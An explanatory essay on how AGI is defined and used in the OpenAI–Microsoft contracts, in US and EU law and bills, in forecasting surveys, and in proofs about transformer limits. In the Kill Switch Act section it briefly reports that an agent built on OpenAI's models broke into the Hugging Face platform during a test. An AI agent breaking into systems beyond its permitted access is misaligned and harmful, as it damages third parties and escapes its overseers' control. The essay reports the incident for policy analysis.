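When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows the wording through the companies' later announcements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI could therefore raise money from its early products without selling AGI, which it had been founded to build.

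According to Aguilera Briones, public reporting and the companies' later disclosures indicate that OpenAI would have made the initial decision on whether it had achieved AGI. OpenAI had also written the definition and stood to gain if the answer was yes. Microsoft had roughly the opposite interest, since its licence was worth more the later AGI arrived.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial test. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI meant systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can also generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion.

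In the passage from The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profit. People often retell this less accurately as "AGI means $100 billion in profit". OpenAI might therefore have argued that it had AGI based on a forecast, years before earning the money. At the time it was running at a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

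The profit threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could be enormously profitable and a general system given away for free would earn nothing. It makes much more sense as a financial condition that the companies labeled AGI. The condition protected Microsoft, whose rights could not lapse until OpenAI had systems capable of paying its early investors in full.

The next version came on October 28, 2025, as OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things would then have changed:

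- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to OpenAI's models through an interface for programmers, lasted only until AGI.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would end once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or after 2030, whichever came first.

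Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Less therefore depended on a declaration of AGI than in 2019, but the stakes were still large. OpenAI's payments were 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the terms that followed. At a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion, the panel's verdict would have affected payments of $10 billion a year.

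The panel fixed the most obvious defect, that OpenAI judged its own case, but it did not fix the definition of AGI. The announcement left out what standard the panel would apply and who would choose its members. Another term in the deal avoided the problem by relying on computing power, which the companies could measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power.

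In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On April 27, Microsoft announced new terms. Its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

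| Terms | Who would decide | Test | What would follow from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | None announced | Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology |
| 2023, according to The Information | OpenAI | Better than humans at most commercially valuable work, and able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Microsoft would lose rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | None announced | Exclusivity, revenue payments and research rights would end; model and product rights would last through 2032 |
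| April 2026 | Nobody, for the payments | None needed | Payments would run to 2030 or the cap regardless |

Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the companies did not explain the change or announce what became of the panel. The panel may indeed still have a small role, because the April announcement doesn't mention the research rights that a verdict could have ended early. But the exclusivity is gone and the payments have an end date and a cap, so there is little left to dispute.

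The companies said they wanted greater predictability. ABC News' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who thought the deal cleared OpenAI's path to selling shares to the public. The clause might have worried investors because they would have had to estimate both when AGI would arrive and when a panel would agree that it had. Two companies with excellent lawyers and close knowledge of the technology chose fixed dates over a clause that depended on AGI.

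### Official texts that name AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined its goal, according to The Washington Times (2024), as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

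Those two descriptions are far apart on DeepMind's levels. A system as good as skilled people might be level 2, while one that beats the sharpest minds at everything is level 5. The gap matters a great deal for a crash programme. The original Manhattan Project could judge its success by whether the bomb exploded, but the managers of an AGI project could announce success at level 2 or keep asking for money until level 5.

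Congress has legislated on AGI without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI, including writing policy for systems that "approach or achieve" it and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

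An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks. The bill, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with nearly the same members and the same reporting deadline. The enacted section uses the bill's definition of "innovation ecosystem" word for word but does not define AGI.

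Losing the definition probably did little harm. Its terms "potential" and "most" are about as vague as anything in OpenAI's charter, and the committee's use of "AGI" doesn't affect anyone's rights. The committee's main duty is to study the subject and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. But the report must cover technologies that "could enable" AGI over several time horizons, so readers will need to know what the committee means by AGI. Given the same intelligence reports, a member who takes it to mean level 1 could say that China already has it, while one who takes it to mean level 5 could call it a distant prospect.

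Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of June 30, 2026 that the department had set up the committee, although the deadline was April 1. They also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

### Measurable substitutes

Drafters have been much more careful with texts that impose duties on companies. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition includes no comparison with human ability, so a model can be general-purpose even if it is much worse than people at everything it does.

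"Significant generality" is vague too, and European regulators have supplemented it with numbers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. The provisions were added late, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to modify the Act to deal with generative models.

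American bills use similar measures. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* describes the tiers of duties in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual independent audit. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

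Companies can usually tell whether they meet these thresholds. The thresholds may still be in the wrong place, because they measure an input (computing power) and a result of sales (revenue) rather than ability. If a better training method cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a tenth, a model that once took $5\times10^{26}$ operations would take $5\times10^{25}$. It would remain above the European threshold but fall below the FRONTIER Act's, with no loss of ability. Improvements after training, such as a better harness or longer chains of thought, may not count toward the training figure at all.

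The Kill Switch Act would apparently not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

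The defence act contains a similar mismatch. Another section requires assessments of "major" AI systems, defined partly as those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems used only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

### The bills of late 2026

By early December Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. AGI plays no part in any of them, going by the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the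 companies.

Some of the new provisions concern AI systems' ability to do AI research. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow and "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Trahan's revision reportedly adds audits and disclosure on the same subject, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A separate bill, described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would have the government track how well AI systems develop their successors.

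This is a better target than a count of operations if the worry is that AI will advance faster than people can control it. But "meaningful" is no more exact than "most". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the trigger for emergency orders in the July version of the bill as an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is no more exact either. These bills leave the hard cases to officials, who can at least revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute.

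A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the proposal in which the term covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Since matching human performance is enough, this is a definition of AGI under another name. In the summary, the term also covers systems that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

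The scope of the ban would depend heavily on how a court read the first part. Under a standard as low as Agüera y Arcas's, the ban would cover products people use every day. If "match" means full marks on Hendrycks's ten abilities, no system with a published score comes close. The second part is closer to what the sponsors presumably fear, though nobody could safely test it.

| Text | How it treats AGI | Operative words or measure | What depends on them |
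|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, 2024 | Defines it | "all cognitive domains" | A proposed crash programme |
| S. 2604, 2025 | Defines it | "most cognitive tasks" | A committee and a report |
| Defence act, section 1535 | Names it without defining it | "approach or achieve" | A committee and a report |
| EU AI Act | Uses a substitute | "significant generality"; $10^{25}$ operations | Duties for developers |
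| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uses a substitute | $10^{26}$ operations; revenue and spending | Reports and audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Uses a substitute | $100 million to train; $500 million earned | Shutdown orders |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Defines something close to it as "superintelligence" | "match or exceed" human performance | A permanent ban |

### Whether the law should define AGI

The case for defining AGI in law starts with the weaknesses of the substitutes. If lawmakers care about what AI systems can do, they should regulate ability, and a count of operations will become a worse guide to ability as methods improve. A definition would also let lawmakers settle duties before anyone knows which company will benefit. Without one, companies decide for themselves when to announce AGI, and an announcement can affect share prices and public policy. Aguilera Briones compares a company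 that sets its own threshold to a firm that writes the safety standard regulating it, and says the public has reason to want somebody else to check the standard even if it is good.

However, a legal threshold would invite disputes on a scale that OpenAI and Microsoft avoided. Researchers disagree about AGI, so developers with billions of dollars at stake could find a respectable expert to argue either that a system had reached the threshold or that it had not. Developers could also design around the threshold. If it required full marks on Hendrycks's ten abilities, a company could avoid heavy legal duties by leaving long-term memory out of the model and selling that memory as a separate product.

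Timing seems to be the most serious difficulty. OpenAI expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", and the Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can do damage while people still disagree about whether anything counts as AGI. Duties that began only at AGI would not have helped in that case. Even the bills that avoid the term may be slow, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

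The case against a general AGI threshold looks considerably stronger for safety rules. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can test for hacking ability, and one worried about runaway AI research can test for the ability to do AI research. A general threshold might be more useful where a law's consequences depend on the breadth of a system's abilities, as with support for workers displaced by AI. Even there, employment and wage figures would be a more direct trigger than a judgment that a system is AGI.

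### Agreeing on the definition first

Aguilera Briones proposes that people settle the definition of AGI before they judge any claim that it has arrived. The proposal applies where something depends on the category itself, such as a contractual right or an announcement that AGI is here. In those cases, more test results can't resolve the question, because the parties haven't agreed which results would count. Research on deceptive or dangerous AI behaviour can go ahead without a definition.

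Besides the five criteria, the method includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system has met it, who checks the certifier, who may change the wording and who gains from a particular verdict. The answers can vary independently. The October 2025 panel, for example, would have brought in an outside check, but the definition was still private and the public had no way to appeal. Aguilera Briones applies the same questions to AI companies' safety policies, which are supposed to trigger precautions when a model crosses a stated threshold of ability. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its policy. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes and has said it hopes to have outside review.

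Much of this is sensible, and the audit would be worth doing for any threshold, even one that didn't mention AGI. It is harder to get people with opposed interests to agree. Aguilera Briones accepts that everyone who could write a definition may have a stake in the answer, so he asks for open procedures instead of a neutral definition. Open procedures help settle who decides, but they don't give rival companies or governments a reason to accept a definition under which they expect to lose.

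Agreement may also not last as long as the proposal needs. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreed definition and a process for applying it, but by the end of April they had rewritten the payment terms so that they needed neither. They could do so because both were parties to the contract. Aguilera Briones points out that a country that adopts someone else's definition in its own rules has no comparable say when that definition is revised. The paper advises such countries to keep enough expertise to challenge an imported definition and to refuse later changes, which would cost far less than building a leading model of their own.

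## Forecasts and the definitions behind them

Published dates for AGI and its near equivalents range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the range comes from differences in what they are predicting. For example, one forecaster may be predicting when AI will take over programming, while another is predicting when it will take over all human jobs.

### Two questions in one survey

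The widest gap comes from a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They answered in autumn 2023, but a journal published the paper only in October 2025, so the results look newer than they are.

Of the respondents, 1,714 were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 were asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

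Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% in 2040, a year that neither of them considers a toss-up. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Earlier surveys had a similar gap:

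| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose 352 respondents put full automation 122 years away.)

This is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do a surgeon's tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest several possible causes.

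One possible reason for the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Someone who gave a 30% chance to a permanent collapse of research would reach a 50% chance of full automation only when their forecast assuming no collapse reached 71%. If that forecast had a long tail, this could be decades after it reached 50%. But 30% would be very pessimistic, so the difference in assumptions probably explains only a small part of the gap.

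The order of the questions seems more promising. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. "Every task" is easy to answer in the abstract, whereas a person who has just pictured a surgeon has a specific obstacle in mind. (The most common category of answer for the last jobs was computer and mathematical work, which many forecasters now expect AI to automate first.)

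Respondents may also have misread one of the questions, for example by counting physical work only when they thought about occupations, or by estimating when AI would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes the second mistake when it describes full automation in this survey as requiring "economic deployment", which the question excluded.

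The fitted curves may have widened the gap further. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The year 2116 was 93 years ahead, so their contribution to that date probably depends on the shape of a curve well past any year they considered.

Even with the same definition, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should also quote 2116, and treat both as rough.

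### Metaculus's lists of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two AGI questions, each of which uses four tests instead of phrases like "every task". The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In both, a single unified system has to pass all four tests, so a collection of specialised programs would not count.

| Question | Test | Has AI passed it? |
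|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a contest for chatbots | Disputed |
| Weakly general | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Yes, by the usual count |
| Weakly general | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Yes, by the usual count |
| Weakly general | Learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and exploring all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Not by February 2026 |
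| General | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not established |
| General | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware | Not established |
| General | At least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The average almost certainly; the minimum is less clear |
| General | At least 90% at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark | Probably within reach |

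The "usual count" for the easier question comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who estimated in February 2026 that AI had passed everything except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to do them all. A newer model could very likely do all three, but the Turing test poses another problem because Metaculus's administrators interpret it as an adversarial test with well-informed judges, who are harder to fool than casual ones.

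Sarma and colleagues note that by 2024 several models had averaged over 86% on MMLU, one of the tests on the harder list. The programming test also looks easy compared with what coding agents now do. The model car is a different sort of obstacle, because progress with text alone won't enable a system to assemble it.

At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. The median for the general system had been about 2070 in 2020. By March 2026 it had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small play-money market with the same criteria, has shown an expected date of 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can pull well past the median.

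Metaculus users also forecast how long superintelligence would take after weak AGI, and the median in October 2025 was 33 months. Adding that to the site's October 2027 date for weak AGI gives mid-2030, about three years before its date for a "general" system. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 332 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the general one. Still, the most natural explanation for the order of these dates is that many users didn't think superintelligence had to include the ability to build a model car, which the "general" question requires.

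Concrete tests let a question resolve without a philosophical argument, but they narrow what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues think this makes such forecasts systematically earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. That seems right, since a system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to run a small business for a month.

### A panel on office work

A more demanding target that leaves out physical work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, along with superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

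- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as people get better at working with AI. But panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

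The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports often drop the assumption, but it changes the forecast. If one person had given the experts' median answers, that person would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. For a 50% chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

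That date is ten years later than the 2047 forecast for HLMI, even though the panel's target is easier in most respects. HLMI includes physical tasks, requires all tasks instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's panel also answered two and a half years later, after a period of very fast progress. If definitions explained the whole spread in dates, the panel's date should have been earlier. The surveys questioned different people in different formats, and together those differences evidently outweighed the easier target.

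### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly dates events that would happen inside an AI company before the rest of the economy had changed much. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Todd lists its milestones as an alternative to arguing about the word AGI. In order of difficulty they are:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
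- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for research: the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further ahead of the company's best human researcher than that person is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's charts use "AGI" for this one.
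- *Artificial superintelligence* beats the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first milestone is less demanding than Todd's summary of it as replacing the entire engineering staff. The test is whether a company would lose less output by giving up its engineers than by giving up its AI. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of work a month without AI, the AI could produce 120 without engineers, and together they produce 2,000. The company would then have an automated coder, even though laying off its engineers would reduce its output by 94%. No company has to make this choice, so outsiders can't observe the answer directly.

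In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had relied mainly on the research group METR's measure of "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

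The uplift method is simple enough to work by hand. Let $u$ be the uplift, so that $u-1$ is the gain over working without AI, and assume that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

$$5\times\log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right)\approx 21\text{ months}$$

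which, counted from August 2026, means May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. If it were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the wait would be 13 months. Large errors in today's uplift therefore shift the date by less than two years, but a doubling time of 10 months would double the wait. The assumption of steady doubling does most of the work.

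Since August, AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. The group adopted this rule after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. The HLMI question assumes no major disruption to science, and the Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI comes this century. Each condition makes the quoted date earlier than the forecaster's overall expectation.

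### Transformative AI

Other forecasts are about AI's effect on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. An economy growing 2% a year would then grow 20% a year, and double in under four years instead of 35.

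Todd likes the term because it picks out what matters most about AI and allows for systems that aren't very general, such as one that is brilliant at scientific research but useless at most jobs. He complains, however, that it gives no guidance on which systems would be transformative. The term is also hard to apply in practice because nobody can test in advance for an industrial revolution, the way a laboratory can test whether a model writes good code. Whether one follows depends on laws, factories and voters as well as on the AI.

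The best-known model with this target is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020. It used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when computing power would be sufficient, and gave a median of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later versions with updated trends give about 2030, but that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the answer by decades.

### A system that can do only remote work

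Suppose that in January 2030 a company releases a system that can do any job a person could do from a laptop. It does this work better than the best professionals and at a tenth of their cost, but it can't control a robot or do any other physical work.

| Target | Would this system resolve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Yes, once somebody runs the tests | All four take place on a screen |
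| Metaculus, general | No | It can't assemble the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes, once most of the panel agrees | Only non-physical work counts |
| HLMI | No | "Every task" includes wiring a house |
| Full automation of labour | No | Surgeons and truck drivers keep their jobs |
| Automated coder | Yes | Programming is remote work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Yes | So is nearly all AI research |
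| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Yes | Only cognitive tasks count |
| Transformative AI | Unknown | It depends on what happens next |

Under OpenAI's charter, the verdict would depend on whether remote work makes up "most" economically valuable work.

Two forecasters could both expect this system in January 2030 and expect robots to catch up in 2045. If one answers the institute's question and the other answers the HLMI question, their dates will be about 15 years apart, and a newspaper could present them as an optimist and a sceptic even though they expect the same developments at the same times.

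With better definitions, people would still disagree about how long the physical gap in this example would last. A system that can do all remote work can do robotics research, so some people would expect the gap to close within a year or two. Others would expect factories, supply chains and safety testing to keep it open for decades.

### What remains in dispute

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but far from all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still predict very different dates. The RAND team had language models write the first drafts and checked them by hand. It separates three events that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability first exists, products include it, and society measurably changes. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on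 jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The review finds that three disputes remain once the definition of AGI is fixed. The largest is whether AGI needs a new approach or can be reached with more computing power, more data and incremental improvements. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't settle it. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems and long, multi-step tasks.

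Forecasts also differ on how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. Some people expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, all in public view. Others think a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company and out of public sight. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep progress slow, so that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI research is automated.

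The last dispute is how fast AI would spread through the economy. US factories took two to four decades to get much more productive after they began adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The speed of adoption matters a lot for forecasts of transformative AI but should hardly matter for forecasts of HLMI, which is about feasibility. So some of the disagreement the review finds after fixing the definition still comes from people forecasting different things.

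The forecasts of November 2026 are a clearer case, because people disagreed about one milestone after reading the same report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

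In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the evidence behind such dates. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests, and that the gap is widening. His criticism applies most directly to forecasts that extrapolate time horizons. The uplift method avoids that problem but relies on programmers' self-reports, which can be badly wrong. In a METR trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

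Forecasters with earlier dates have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public were the most over-cautious, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel fits this pattern. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

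That is a good reason to discount the panel's forecast of 2050, but it doesn't show that 2027 is right, since AI can beat forecasts on tests while lagging in ordinary work. Detailed records of how much AI speeds up research would help to distinguish test performance from usefulness at work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's researchers examined such data at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research.

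## What has been proved about the limits of transformers

People who think AGI needs a new approach sometimes look to mathematics, since a proof that transformers can't do something would be stronger evidence than any benchmark. Several such proofs exist, but most concern a single forward pass on inputs of unlimited length, which is very different from how a product works when it writes out its reasoning, keeps notes and runs programs.

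### What one forward pass can compute

Computer scientists often classify a problem by the kind of circuit needed to solve it. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If gates work in parallel wherever possible, depth measures how long the circuit takes to run.

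The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but only as some fixed power of the input's length. A threshold gate turns on when at least a set number of its inputs are on. Even with fixed depth, these circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, add up a long list of them, and determine whether most of a million votes are "yes".

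*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth, provided that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. The number of bits may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so squaring the length doubles the bits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a circuit of fixed depth can do the weighted sums and other simple arithmetic in each layer. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

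*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, and the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Real models are weaker in one respect, because their numerical precision is fixed however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a network, if it rounds after every addition, falls into a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates. It can't compute whether the number of 1s in a long enough string of bits is odd or even.

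Merrill and Sabharwal listed problems that a forward pass cannot solve exactly, such as systems of linear equations, if TC⁰ is as small as most researchers believe, which nobody has proved. People who quote this result often leave out its limits. It applies to inputs that are "large enough", with no length specified, and mainly concerns exact answers. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do.

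They also proposed a more speculative "parallelism tradeoff". Any design that does as much of its work in parallel as a transformer, and so trains as quickly, would probably have similar limits. If so, the limits come from the way developers train models at large scale, and replacing attention wouldn't remove them.

### Five cups

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is a shell game. Five cups, labelled A to E, start in alphabetical order in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the problem is to find the final order. If the swaps are of positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, and finally 1 and 4, the cups end in the order C D E A B.

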